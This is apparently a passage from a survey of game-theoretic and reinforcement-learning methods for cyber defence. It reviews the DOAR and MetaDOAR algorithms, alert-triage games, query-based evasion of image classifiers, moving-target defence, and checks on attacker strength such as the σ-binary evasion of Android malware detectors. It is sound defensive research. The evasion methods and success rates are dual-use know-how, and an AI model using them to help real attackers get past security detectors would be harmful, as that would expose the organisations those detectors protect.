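For poisoning attacks, the defender's strategy has to be a training procedure, such as "collect traffic for a week, remove outliers, then train", because a detector that has finished learning can't be poisoned. To evaluate one poisoning attempt, the researcher must run the whole procedure on the corrupted data and measure how the resulting detector performs. If training takes ten minutes, a search through 500 attempts takes more than three days. CyGym, the simulator from the Volt Typhoon study, already includes this training in the game.

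### Acting on many machines at once

Lanier and Vorobeychik ran into another obstacle in CyGym, where one action can target any set of devices. Ten devices form 1,023 different sets, and a thousand form more than 10³⁰⁰. These counts don't include the attacker's choice of exploit.

In a standard actor-critic method, the actor network proposes an action and the critic estimates its value, the Q(s, a) of Q-learning. When an action combines several choices, the actor outputs a long list of numbers, and the program turns each part of the list into a choice separately. Choices that each look reasonable can combine poorly, and training tends to get stuck on such combinations.

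DOAR, the algorithm behind the CyGym results, uses the critic to build the action one device at a time. For each device, DOAR lists every move that affects only that device, including doing nothing. The critic scores each move, and DOAR picks one of the five best at random, favouring higher scores. It then merges the picks for all the devices into a single action. For a network of 1,000 devices with 20 possible moves each, the critic computes about 20,000 scores.

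This shortcut misses actions that are valuable only in combination. An extortionist, for example, may earn nothing from encrypting a company's files on one server without also attacking the backups on another. If the critic assigns little value to attacking either server alone, DOAR may never try attacking both together. A merged action also has only one type, so if the best move is to clean one device and upgrade another, at least one of them gets the wrong action.

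Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that DOAR can miss such combinations, but argue that the method needs only a better response, not the best one. Any better response lets the loop make progress, but DOAR could stop finding improvements while a profitable attack on two servers remains, so stopping does not show that the loop has finished.

The results on ten devices may also not apply to larger networks. When Lanier and Vorobeychik enlarged the network, the defender scanned less often, because each scan covered a smaller share of the machines, and the attacker compromised more machines.

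### MetaDOAR

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, extended the method to networks of up to 10,000 devices. Their algorithm, MetaDOAR, adds a small model that chooses which devices DOAR may act on at each step. The model scores every device using its number of connections, whether the player can see it, whether the attacker owns it, and a summary of the current situation. DOAR then considers only the k highest-scoring devices, where

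k = α · log₁₀(number of devices), rounded up.

With α = 1, the setting in the main experiments, MetaDOAR considers three devices on a network of 1,000 and four on a network of 10,000. It learns the scores from experience, raising those of the devices selected at a step if the reward is high and lowering them if it is low. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's recent estimates and reuses them in similar situations, discarding an estimate when the device or one of its neighbours changes.

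Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if ignoring most of the network's devices never lowers the value of the best available action by more than Δ, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. They set γ to 0.99, so the total loss could be as much as 100Δ. The proof assumes a perfect critic and leaves out errors from reusing old estimates. It also gives no way to measure Δ, so a user can't calculate how far the result is from an equilibrium.

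They compared MetaDOAR with six other methods: DOAR itself, two multi-agent versions of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, and three hierarchical methods, which split decisions between levels. The table shows the average payoff per device:

| Devices | DOAR | Best of the other five | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
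| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR has the highest average payoff at every network size, and about twice DOAR's payoff on 1,000 devices. But each average comes from only two training runs. On ten devices the error margins exceed ±20 points, so the lead over the best alternative is not evidence that MetaDOAR is better. DOAR's payoff falls from 24.88 to 0.008 and then rises to 0.996 as the network grows, which also suggests that chance had a large effect on the results.

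A bigger problem is that the measure averages both players' payoffs. The paper describes the game as zero-sum, which would make this average always zero, but the experiments reuse CyGym's rewards, which are not zero-sum. In those rewards, the attacker's gains from compromised devices cancel against the defender's losses, so the average mostly reflects completed work minus the deductions for both sides' actions. Two players who left each other alone could score well. A higher average therefore doesn't show that either side plays better or that the pair is closer to equilibrium.

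The evidence on speed and memory use is more convincing. In tests on up to 20,000 devices, the multi-agent reinforcement learning methods ran out of memory on the largest network, while MetaDOAR kept working. But its choice of devices seems to matter surprisingly little. On a network of 1,000 devices, its payoffs were 138.7, 138.9 and 135.1 when it could consider 3, 15 and 150 devices at a time, respectively. Perhaps a few well-connected devices determine the outcome, or the average payoff is too coarse to show the difference.

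### Evolution compared with reinforcement learning

The response step can use any learning algorithm. *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* (Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues, 2023) compares several on two simulated networks. Each algorithm trained an attacker and a defender together, using the opponent's current version or small variations of it rather than an archive of earlier opponents, as double oracle does. The researchers then tested every attacker against every defender.

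The reinforcement learning algorithm was an actor-critic method. The evolutionary algorithms make random changes to a neural network's parameters, let the altered networks play, and shift the parameters towards the versions that scored best. They don't use gradients. Abrupt evolution tries one altered network at a time and adopts it outright if it wins, while gradual evolution moves only part of the way towards the winner. The cross-entropy method tests a group of altered networks and takes a weighted average of the best. Two hybrids alternated between actor-critic learning and evolution.

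The main comparison used CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, with a network of six machines. The attacker had 1,542 possible actions. The defender had seven, since it could wipe and reinstall any one of the six machines or do nothing. The game was zero-sum, and each algorithm trained for 24 hours. These are the attacker's rewards, averaged across all the opponents, so a good defender has a low number:

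| Training method | Reward as attacker | Reward allowed as defender |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 349 | 296 |
| Actor-critic with gradual evolution | 345 | 189 |
| Actor-critic with cross-entropy | 340 | 233 |
| Gradual evolution | 323 | 205 |
| Cross-entropy | 293 | 216 |
| Abrupt evolution | 98 | 300 |
| Untrained, acting at random | 38 | 279 |
| No defender | n/a | 325 |

Actor-critic learning produced the best attacker but a defender worse than random. Shashkov and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too unstable from the defender's side for this method. The hybrid with gradual evolution produced an attacker nearly as good as the best one, and it also produced the best defender, against which every attacker earned its lowest reward.

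They trained only one neural network per algorithm and warn against drawing statistical conclusions from the comparison. The gap between 349 and 345 is too small to matter. The trained agents work only on the computer network they trained on. The averages include weak opponents, so they don't measure how well a defender would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

Two design choices also improved the attacker. Cross-entropy training produced an attacker that earned an average of 234 when every attacker in a group played every defender, and 194 without this round-robin. A network that chose the attack type, target, source and stolen password in sequence earned 295, while one that chose them all at once earned 217 and needed three times as many parameters. Choosing in sequence is an alternative to DOAR's method for handling combined actions, though the attacker here targets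 only one machine at a time.

The other network, SNAPT, had only three machines. The best attacker on it, trained with a mixture of tree search and evolution, won an average of 68 games out of 100. It won every game against three of the trained defenders but won fewer against others. No attacker was best against every defender, which is the same pattern that causes cycling when attackers and defenders are retrained in turn. When both sides could also search ahead during play, all the agents did about equally well and the untrained attacker won most often, probably because the search was so strong that training hardly mattered.

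### Can both sides simply learn at once?

In self-play, both sides keep learning against each other's current policy, without an archive or separate best-response runs. This takes less compute than PSRO, but researchers have long distrusted it in games with hidden information because the policies tend to cycle, as A and B did.

Rudolph and colleagues argue that the field gave up on self-play too early. They studied policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. One of these, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy π by maximising

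E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ),

where q(A) is the estimated value of an action A drawn from π, πₜ is the current policy, and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The last term keeps each update small. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference ρ, often one that chooses all actions equally often. In the two-detector example, the defender would shift a little probability from A to B after each attack instead of switching completely, and the pull towards an even mixture would damp the swings. The result lies slightly off the true equilibrium unless α shrinks during training.

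PPO has similar features, and Rudolph and colleagues suspected it had done badly in earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned it properly. They tested this on five two-player zero-sum games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. These games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, even though a player can face millions of different situations. In about 7,000 training runs, PSRO and three other specialised methods did not outperform PPO and its relatives.

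This is strong evidence that PSRO should not be the default choice. Rudolph and colleagues list network security and intrusion response among the areas that might benefit, but they did not test any cyber games, or any general-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player a minimum payoff.

Self-play methods are also still improving. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO. On a set of mid-sized games, VRPO had more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO variants and magnetic mirror descent, and used about 5% more computation.

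### Choosing a method

If both sides choose from a fixed list of strategies, a researcher can solve the zero-sum game without these methods. With 15 detectors and eight attacks, a linear program solves it directly from the table of 120 detection rates. Double oracle is useful when there are too many strategies to list but a program can still compute exact best responses, for example when an attacker looks for the easiest path through a known network. The researcher should then run it until neither side can improve.

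For larger games, the choice depends heavily on the speed of the simulator. If PSRO runs for ten rounds and trains one policy per side in each round, with 10,000 practice games per policy, it needs 200,000 practice games. These take about five and a half hours at a tenth of a second per game, but 139 days at a minute per game. Estimating the payoffs for the restricted game adds to that time.

Well-tuned PPO in self-play is a sensible first attempt when the simulator is fast and the game is zero-sum. PSRO is a better fit for general-sum games, or when the researcher wants to keep varied attackers to test later defences. In a general-sum game, however, even the restricted equilibrium can be hard to compute, and there may be several. Evolutionary methods are worth trying when the defender learns badly from gradients, as in CyberBattleSim. On a network with thousands of devices, any of these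 methods needs a way to narrow down the actions, and the researcher should check whether the attacker gains from being allowed to act on the excluded devices.

Researchers using a slow simulator or real software need to compute fewer responses and choose them more carefully. Bighashdel and colleagues describe several ways to save work, such as starting each new policy from an old one, training policies in parallel, and learning a fast approximation of the simulator while PSRO runs. Another way is to train against an equal mixture of the old policies, which removes the need to estimate the payoff of every pair. If these methods are still too slow, the researcher can solve the game for a small set of measured attacks and spend the remaining time on one long search for an attack that beats the resulting defence.

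## What happened when learned defences met adaptive attackers

Researchers have tried these methods on learned defences in five studies. Two concern detection. One trains a policy that picks which intrusion alerts to investigate, and the other protects an image classifier from an attacker who keeps sending it test inputs. The other three concern agents that defend a network by cleaning, hardening or resetting its machines.

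### Choosing which alerts to investigate

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, and most are false alarms. If a team always works through them in the same order, an attacker can use attacks whose alerts come last. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to choose which alerts to investigate, against an attacker trained to avoid investigation.

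The main test used CICIDS2017, a public dataset of traffic from a network of ten ordinary desktops and five attacking laptops. The alerts came from Suricata, an open-source detector that compares traffic with written rules. The only learned part of the defence was the policy that picks alerts.

The game runs in half-hour periods. Normal traffic sets off false alerts. The attacker sees the waiting alerts, knows the defender's policy, and picks from a list of seven attacks. Each attack takes a set number of minutes, and the total is capped. The attacks set off alerts of their own. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type and decides how many of each to investigate. Investigating any one alert from an attack exposes that attack. For each attack it misses, the defender loses a fixed amount, based on a standard severity score, and the attacker gains the same amount.

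Suppose an attack raises S alerts of a type that has N alerts in total, and the defender investigates n of them at random. The attack escapes with probability

C(N − S, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the data, a web attack raised six alerts of the type "bad-unknown", which normal traffic set off about 1,600 times per period. A defender who investigates 160 of these 1,606 alerts misses all six with a probability of about 0.9⁶, or 0.53. An infiltration attack raised 862 alerts of the same type and would almost never escape.

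Tong and colleagues solved the game with double oracle and trained each response with an actor-critic method. The defender's network outputs a share of the budget for each alert type, because there are too many possible sets of alerts to list. The attacker's network outputs a probability for each attack. The algorithm usually stopped in fewer than ten rounds.

Against the trained attacker, the computed policy did 50% better than one that split the budget evenly among the alert types. The even split did much better than Suricata's built-in priorities, probably because a defender who follows those priorities never gets past the top-priority alerts. Two of the seven alert types have top priority, and normal traffic sets off about 48,100 of these alerts per period, but the defender can investigate only 1,000. Four of the seven attacks, including the web attack, raise no top-priority alerts, so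 an attacker can use them freely against this defender.

The policy still performed well when some of its assumptions were wrong. Misjudging the attacker's budget made the defender's result only about 5% worse. The policy also still beat both alternatives against two simpler attackers, one that spread its budget evenly and one that chose the most damaging attacks first.

A second test used a detector that does learn, a linear classifier trained on credit card data. Fewer than 0.2% of the dataset's 284,807 transactions are fraudulent. Tong and colleagues also compared their policy with two older game-theoretic methods, GAIN and RIO, which plan for only one period at a time. Against the trained attacker, the new policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, and the older methods sometimes did worse than an even split. But against the attacker that chose the most damaging fraud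 first, RIO did 8% to 13% better than the new policy. An attacker who planned more carefully could make RIO's result nearly 18% worse, the same weakness detector A had in the earlier example.

These results are good evidence for a trained, randomised policy when attackers know the team's routine. They are weaker evidence about attackers who alter their attacks, because the attacker in this game can choose an attack but cannot change how many alerts it raises. Tong and colleagues removed the dataset's eighth attack, distributed denial of service, from the game because it set off no alerts, so no choice of alerts to investigate could catch it.

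An evasion attack would aim to avoid raising alerts. If the attacker could disguise the web attack so that it raised one alert instead of six, its chance of escaping the 160 investigations would rise from 0.53 to 0.90. The number of false alerts is also partly artificial, because ten desktops produce far fewer than a real office would and the researchers multiplied the averages by 100 to compensate.

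### Misleading an attacker who queries the classifier

In *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can change the input itself but sees only the label that the classifier returns for each query. The hacker groups on VirusTotal had much the same feedback, since they saw only whether a scanner had flagged their malware. All the experiments used images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

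Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a picture of a cat as a truck. The attack starts with a picture of a truck and changes it step by step to look more like the cat, checking that the classifier still labels it a truck. The smaller the remaining distance between the altered picture and the cat, the better the attack has worked. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the two pictures start 20.01 apart on average.

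The study used two published attacks. BAGS tries random changes, and HSJA uses batches of queries to estimate which way to move along the boundary between the two labels.

The defender can recognise both attacks because they send many similar queries. A neural network converts each query into a list of numbers, placing similar images close together. If a query falls within a certain radius of the last one classed as part of an attack, the system misdirects the attacker by returning the second most likely label instead of the most likely one. The basic version of the defence keeps the radius fixed, while an adaptive version uses reinforcement learning to set it for each query.

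The adaptive attacker also uses reinforcement learning to adjust the settings of its attack, such as step size. Against the stronger CIFAR-10 defences, it can also rotate, shift or otherwise transform the images so that its queries look less alike.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained each side against the best fixed policy they had found for the other. These are the average distances that remained on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries, so the attacker wants a low number:

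| Attacker | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 7.22 | 0.42 |
| Adaptive | None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Standard | Fixed radius | 15.17 | 9.21 |
| Adaptive | Fixed radius | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Standard | Adaptive | 20.00 | 15.37 |
| Retrained against the adaptive defence | Adaptive, no longer learning | 1.18 | 10.69 |
| Same attacker, no longer learning | Retrained against that attacker | 16.07 | 15.69 |

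The adaptive defence looks perfect against the standard BAGS attack, which makes almost no progress from its starting distance of 20.01. After retraining, the attacker reduces the distance to 1.18, but it rises to 16.07 when the defender retrains in turn. The same back-and-forth occurred with detectors A and B. HSJA recovers much less because transforming the images interferes with its estimates of the decision boundary.

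When both sides learned at the same time, the outcome depended heavily on the training settings and rewards. With BAGS, the final distance ranged from 5.73 in the attacker's best case to 18.06 in the defender's. Computing an equilibrium mixture of the policies could have narrowed this range, but the study did not do so.

The adaptive defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. The unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier was right 91.7% of the time. Adding the defence lowered this by less than half a percentage point when half the queries were attacks, and by about one point when none were. Adversarial training lowered it to 87.8%, and raised the distance left by standard HSJA only from 0.42 to 0.76. However, adversarial training offers some protection against many kinds of attack, whereas the adaptive defence mainly stops the kind it trained on.

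Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also respond to the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers don't compute gradients. They argue that attackers could do so without seeing inside the detector. Let τ be a series of queries, r(τ) the number that the defence fails to intercept, and π the attacker's policy, with parameters θ. A standard result in reinforcement learning gives

∇ E[r(τ)] = E[ r(τ) · ∇ log π(τ) ],

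where both gradients are with respect to θ. The right-hand side contains the gradient of the attacker's own policy but not of the detector. The attacker can therefore estimate it by running many attacks and counting the queries that get through.

This shows how an attacker could improve, but training can get stuck, so the attacker may not find the best policy. Counting successful queries is also harder when the defender returns false labels instead of refusing to answer. In the experiments, the attacker's reward depended mainly on how much it reduced the distance.

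The paper leaves malware and intrusion detection to future work. Its method may suit them, because the attacker acts on the object itself and doesn't have to turn a list of features back into a program. But these attacks move gradually from one image to another, and a program halfway between harmless and malicious would probably not run. Distance from the original input may also be the wrong way to judge an attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues expect small changes to remain important outside images, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that a botnet operator can make large changes to traffic with almost no downside.

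### Several training methods for each side

An attacker's training method can affect whether it finds a weakness in a network game. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (2025), Palmer, Swaby and colleagues therefore extended double oracle to include several training methods, an approach they call multiple response oracles. If one method finds an attack that gains 3 against the current defence and another finds one that gains 5, the defence is exploitable by at least 5, and a researcher who used only the first method would underestimate its exploitability.

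Training all these responses takes a lot of computing, so Palmer and colleagues also used potential-based reward shaping to speed it up. Suppose an attacker earns nothing until it reaches a database five machines away. Early in training it almost never gets there, so it receives no sign that it is making progress. With reward shaping, the researcher gives every state s a score Φ(s), for example a higher score the closer the attacker is to the database. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

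γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If the final state has a score of zero, the discounted extras from a whole game add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. All the scores in between cancel out. Every policy therefore gets the same total from the extras, and the best response stays the same. An attacker that moves closer and then retreats gains nothing overall. Shaping can still affect which policy a short training run finds, so it does not guarantee a good response.

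Miles, in *AI vs. AI*, a conference poster by one of Palmer's co-authors, reports results for the approach on two simulated networks, CAGE Challenge 2 and PrimAITE. The defence is a mixture of agents from successive rounds of training, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. The poster measures exploitability as the payoff the attacker gains by switching from its current mixture to a newly trained response:

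| Simulated network | How the attacker trained | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

Exploitability fell by 81% on PrimAITE and to below zero on CAGE Challenge 2. Miles presents a value below zero as the desired outcome because the attacker could not find a way to win.

True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current mixture and gain zero. A value of −12.50 means that the new attacker did worse than the mixture it was supposed to improve on. The defence may have become very hard to beat, or the training may have missed a good attack. The number alone doesn't show which happened, and the poster does not state how long the attackers trained or how many attempts they had.

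The measure also covers only the attacker's possible gain. Even when the attacker has no better option, the defender could improve its own payoff by switching policies, for example by dropping a burdensome precaution that stops no attacks. The results are therefore evidence that the defences became harder for these attackers to exploit, but not that the two sides reached an equilibrium.

### Attackers who know more or less about the network

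In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) studied how much a defender should assume the attacker knows. They adapted Yawning Titan, a simulator for training defence agents, to train the attacker and the defender at the same time, each with its own copy of PPO.

The attacker spreads ransomware through a randomly generated network of 50 machines and wins if it controls more than 80% of them. It can try a basic attack that may fail, use a more expensive zero-day attack that always works, move between machines it already controls, or end the game and collect its reward. The defender wins by removing the attacker or lasting 500 steps. It can scan for compromised machines, make machines harder to attack, or restore them to their original state.

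The defender also has to deal with false alarms. If an attacker's action raises an alert with probability p, and harmless activity independently raises one with probability q, an alert appears with probability p + q − pq. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, that probability is 0.6. The defender can't tell from the alert alone whether the attack or harmless activity caused it.

Galinkin and colleagues trained one defender in an "optimistic" setting, where the attacker sees only the machines it controls and their neighbours, and another in a "pessimistic" setting, where the attacker has the same information as the defender. They trained each defender for 3,000 games and tested both in both settings, with 500 games per test. Each did relatively better in the setting it had trained in, but the optimistic defender did better on average.

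The pessimistic defender restored machines more often than the optimistic one (41.9% of its actions, compared with 33.4%), and restoring carries the largest penalty of any action. Training the pessimistic defender for up to 10,000 games made its results worse.

Galinkin and colleagues call the difference the "price of pessimism", meaning what the defender loses by overestimating the attacker. But some of it may be a failure of training, because they report that the pessimistic defender learned to limit its losses and stopped searching for a way to win. A better learning algorithm might have found a policy that worked well against both kinds of attacker. The experiment supports training against attackers with realistic knowledge when using PPO, but it doesn't show that planning for the worst case is a mistake in general.

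Both defenders also did well against NSARed, a scripted attacker they had not faced in training. This is encouraging because a defence agent will face attackers it has never seen. Galinkin and colleagues take this as a sign that learning attackers make better training partners than scripted ones, but they did not train another defender against scripted attackers for comparison. They also tested the defenders against only one unseen script, which may have been easy to beat.

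The study includes another kind of adaptation, in which the attacker adjusts during an intrusion without retraining. The attacker combines three policies it has already learned. The first, P, comes from ordinary training, the second, P₊, from training against a defender that does nothing, and the third, P₋, from training against a defender that sees everything. It chooses actions with the probabilities

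γP + (1 − γ)[(1 − μ)P₊ + μP₋],

where γ is its confidence in its ordinary policy (not the discount factor here) and μ is its estimate of how strongly the defender suspects an intrusion. When the defender takes back a machine, the attacker lowers γ and updates μ. This matches how a cautious intruder might behave, but it made little difference against the optimistic defender. An attacker with limited knowledge did slightly worse than when it used its ordinary policy, and one with full knowledge did slightly better.

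### Moving-target defence

A moving-target defence keeps changing the network so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, modelled this as a contest over ten servers, building on an earlier game by Prakash and Wellman. The attacker probes one server at a time, and the defender can reset one at a time. If an attacker has already probed a server ρ times since its last reset, the next probe takes it over with probability

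1 − e^(−α(ρ + 1)).

With α at 0.05, the study's standard value, the first probe succeeds about 5% of the time and the eighth about 33%. Seven probes in a row have a 75% chance of taking over the server. A reset erases the attacker's progress but takes the server offline for seven steps. If the defender resets a different server every four steps, an average of 1.75 of the ten servers are offline.

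The players' aims determine how costly this is. Each player's payoff is

u = w · f(n_c/M) + (1 − w) · f((n_c + n_d)/M),

where M is the number of servers, n_c is how many the player controls and has online, n_d is how many are offline, and f is an increasing function. The attacker also pays for each probe. A player with w = 1 benefits only from working servers under its control, while a player with w = 0 benefits from offline servers too.

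In the standard version, the defender has w = 1 and the attacker has w = 0, so each reset gives the attacker part of what it wants but also removes its access. If the attacker instead has w = 1 and wants to use the servers, taking them offline hurts both sides, so the game is general-sum.

Eghtesad and colleagues started with simple strategies for both sides, such as resetting servers at regular intervals. They then added policies using double oracle and deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Because the defender can't see who controls a server, they also gave the defender a compact record of past events.

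They conclude that the approach finds optimal policies with a manageable amount of computation. "Optimal" is too strong if it means no better policy exists, because deep Q-learning only approximates a best response. The model is more useful for comparing defences against attackers with different aims.

### What the attackers were able to attack

The five studies all include an attacker that learns, but they differ in what it can change:

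| Study | Learned part of the defence | What the attacker controls | Tested on | How the two sides adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Choice of alerts, plus the fraud detector | Which attacks to launch | CICIDS2017 traffic and card transactions | Double oracle |
| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Image classifier and query filter | The inputs themselves | MNIST and CIFAR-10 images | Retrained in turn, or both at once |
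| Palmer and colleagues | Response agent | Moves on the network | Simulated networks | Double oracle with several training methods |
| Galinkin and colleagues | Response agent | Moves on the network | Yawning Titan simulator | Both at once |
| Eghtesad and colleagues | Choice of servers to reset | Which servers to probe | Simulated servers | Double oracle |

Only Tsingenopoulos et al. let the attacker craft inputs to fool a trained model. In the studies by Palmer et al., Galinkin et al. and Eghtesad et al., the attacker is a stronger network intruder. It may discover that a defence agent responds badly to a certain sequence of moves, and then repeat that sequence. This exploits the agent's policy without falsifying its readings or corrupting its training data. Miles warns that attackers could target the defence agent itself, but the poster describes no such attack in its exploitability tests.

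In the alert game of Tong and colleagues, the attacker has limited control over the alert counts that the learned policy reads. It knows the policy and chooses attacks that the policy is likely to miss, and those attacks change the counts. But it can't redesign an attack to produce a particular set of alerts, or create fake alerts to distract the defender.

No attacker in these studies both crafts inputs against a learned model and learns how to move through a network. Some earlier experiments come close. Han and colleagues combine false readings with an intrusion, but the intrusion follows a fixed rule. In CyberMARL, the attacker and the detector both learn, but there is no network to move through.

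*CyGym* probably comes closest to combining the two kinds of attack. In it, Lanier and Vorobeychik put a trained detector inside a network game, but the attacker in the Volt Typhoon case study could not disguise its traffic. Their 2026 paper, which is about larger networks, does not combine the two either, though a newer study may.

A researcher could build the combined game from existing parts by letting the attacker choose a machine, an exploit and a way to disguise the resulting traffic, and then running the disguised traffic through the detector.

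Testing the detector and the response agent separately can hide how much they affect each other. Suppose an intrusion takes ten actions and each independently raises an alert with probability 0.3. The intruder then completes all ten without an alert only 3% of the time. If it disguises its traffic well enough to lower that probability to 0.05, it avoids every alert 60% of the time. A response agent trained at the higher alert rate might also have learned to wait for a second or third alert before acting, and the disguised intruder would often not trigger that many.

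## Checking that the attacker was strong enough and the payoffs accurate

All the results so far depend on attackers that the researchers built or trained themselves, and most also depend on payoffs estimated by simulation. If an attacker misses a weakness, the defence looks better than it is. If the estimated payoffs are wrong, the equilibrium can favour the wrong policies.

### Measuring exploitability

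For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, exploitability is the larger of the two players' possible gains from switching:

ε(π₁, π₂) = max over i of [ max over π′ᵢ of Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π₁, π₂) ]

In the third round of double oracle in the two-detector example, the defender runs B and the attacker sends the version altered to evade A, for a detection rate of 0.70. The defender can't gain by switching, since the detection rate with A would be only 0.20. The attacker can lower the rate to 0.30 by sending the version altered to evade B, so the exploitability is 0.40. Some papers instead report the sum of the two players' gains, known as NashConv, and others report the average, which would be 0.20 here.

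The inner maximum covers every policy a player could use. In a large game nobody can compute it, so researchers train a policy against the fixed opponent and measure how much it gains. The trained policy is one of those the maximum covers, so its true average gain can't exceed the maximum, and the result is only a lower bound on exploitability. If the attack search in round three never finds the version altered to evade B, the measured exploitability is 0 and the measured detection rate is 0.70, when the true worst case is 0.30.

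If a researcher trains twenty attackers and reports the best score, that score is likely to be too high, because measurements are noisy and the top attacker tends to be one that got lucky in its test games. The researcher should test that attacker on a new set of games and report the new score.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much of a policy's exploitability trained opponents find in two games small enough to compute it exactly, liar's dice and a simplified poker. Opponents that used neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the true NashConv. The paper also shows why a strong opponent cannot replace one trained against the policy being tested. A strategy from a standard poker solver won an average of 0.72 units per game from a player trained with an actor-critic method, while the best possible opponent would have won 2.39.

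### Five checks on the attacker

**The attacker should know everything about the defence except its random draws.** In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) show how much this matters. They tested eight detectors on 23,196 Android apps, each reduced to 10,000 yes-or-no features. The most elaborate detector, PAD-SMA, consists of a malware classifier and a second model that flags apps that look altered. In the version they tested, a flagged app counts as malicious.

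An attack that ignored the second model succeeded 3.32% of the time. An attack on both models succeeded 94.56% of the time. It looks for changes that minimise

L_classifier + C · L_flag + (approximate share of features changed),

where L_classifier falls as the app looks more harmless, L_flag falls as it looks less altered, and C sets the balance between the two. The search tries several values of C. A defence fails this check if the attack's success rate jumps once the attacker takes the whole defence into account.

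A limit on the attacker's changes or queries may be part of the game, because real attackers face such limits too. A limit on computing time usually only reflects the resources the researcher has, so the researcher should keep raising it until the attacker stops improving. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran each gradient-based attack for 10,000 steps, although many stopped improving earlier. If the attacker is still improving at the longest computing time tested, the check has failed.

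The limit on how many features the attacker can change can also affect which defence looks better. With at most ten changed features, the attack succeeded 36% of the time against PAD-SMA and 23% against AT-MaxMA, a classifier trained on a mixture of attacks. With no limit, the rates were 95% against PAD-SMA and 97% against AT-MaxMA.

A flat curve doesn't by itself show that the attacker was strong enough. The attack that ignored PAD-SMA's second model also had a nearly flat curve, and allowing it more changes would never have revealed the weakness.

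How much training an attacker needs is also worth reporting. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, because a perfect opponent beats both, but the first program's weakness is much harder to find.

**Use several unlike attack methods.** PAD-SMA had already faced 15 gradient-based attacks in an earlier evaluation, with no limit on the number of changes, and none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi blame weak results like these on too few steps, settings not tuned to each defence, and poor handling of yes-or-no features. Their own attack, σ-binary, is designed for such features. These are the success rates for six of the seven methods they tried, with no limit on changes:

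| Attack method | Success against AT-MaxMA | Success against PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, which seeks the smallest overall change | 65% | 37% |
| PGD (many small gradient steps), ℓ₁ version | 33% | 69% |
| PGD, ℓ₂ version | 92% | 80% |
| Mimicry, which imitates harmless apps without using gradients | 83% | 67% |
| σ-zero, which changes few features | 93% | 80% |
| σ-binary | 97% | 95% |

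A researcher who used only the ℓ₁ version of PGD would conclude that AT-MaxMA was much safer than PAD-SMA, while one who used only the ℓ₂ version, which differs only in how it measures a step, would favour PAD-SMA. A defence fails this check when one attack does much better against it than the others do, and the result to report is that of the most successful attack.

The same attack can give very different results depending on how its output is rounded. A gradient attack may set a permission feature to 0.4, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Rounding every feature to the nearest whole number can undo many of the attack's changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead apply the changes one at a time, largest first, until the app evades the detector. This raised the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate against PAD-SMA to 37%, compared with 8% for the better of two older rounding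 methods.

All these attacks changed feature lists without producing working apps, so the 95% figure could overstate what a real attacker would achieve. It is still good evidence that the earlier tests were too weak, because they were also gradient-based attacks on the same kind of defence.

Timbers and colleagues found the same benefit from using different methods in a large poker game. One method trained an opponent, and the other combined a short search with a hand-written poker rule that assumes an opponent who calls. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found 69% of the true exploitability and the search found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the search 65%.

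**The final test should include attackers trained from scratch, with different random starting points.** PSRO often saves time by starting each new attacker from an old one, which may leave the new attacker stuck with a similar strategy. If each training run has a 20% chance of finding a weakness, one run will usually miss it, five runs will find it 67% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to reach 95%. Widely scattered scores, or a new attacker that does much better than all the old ones, are warning signs that some runs are missing weaknesses. The researcher should report the best attacker's score, because averaging it with the scores from failed runs hides the weakness.

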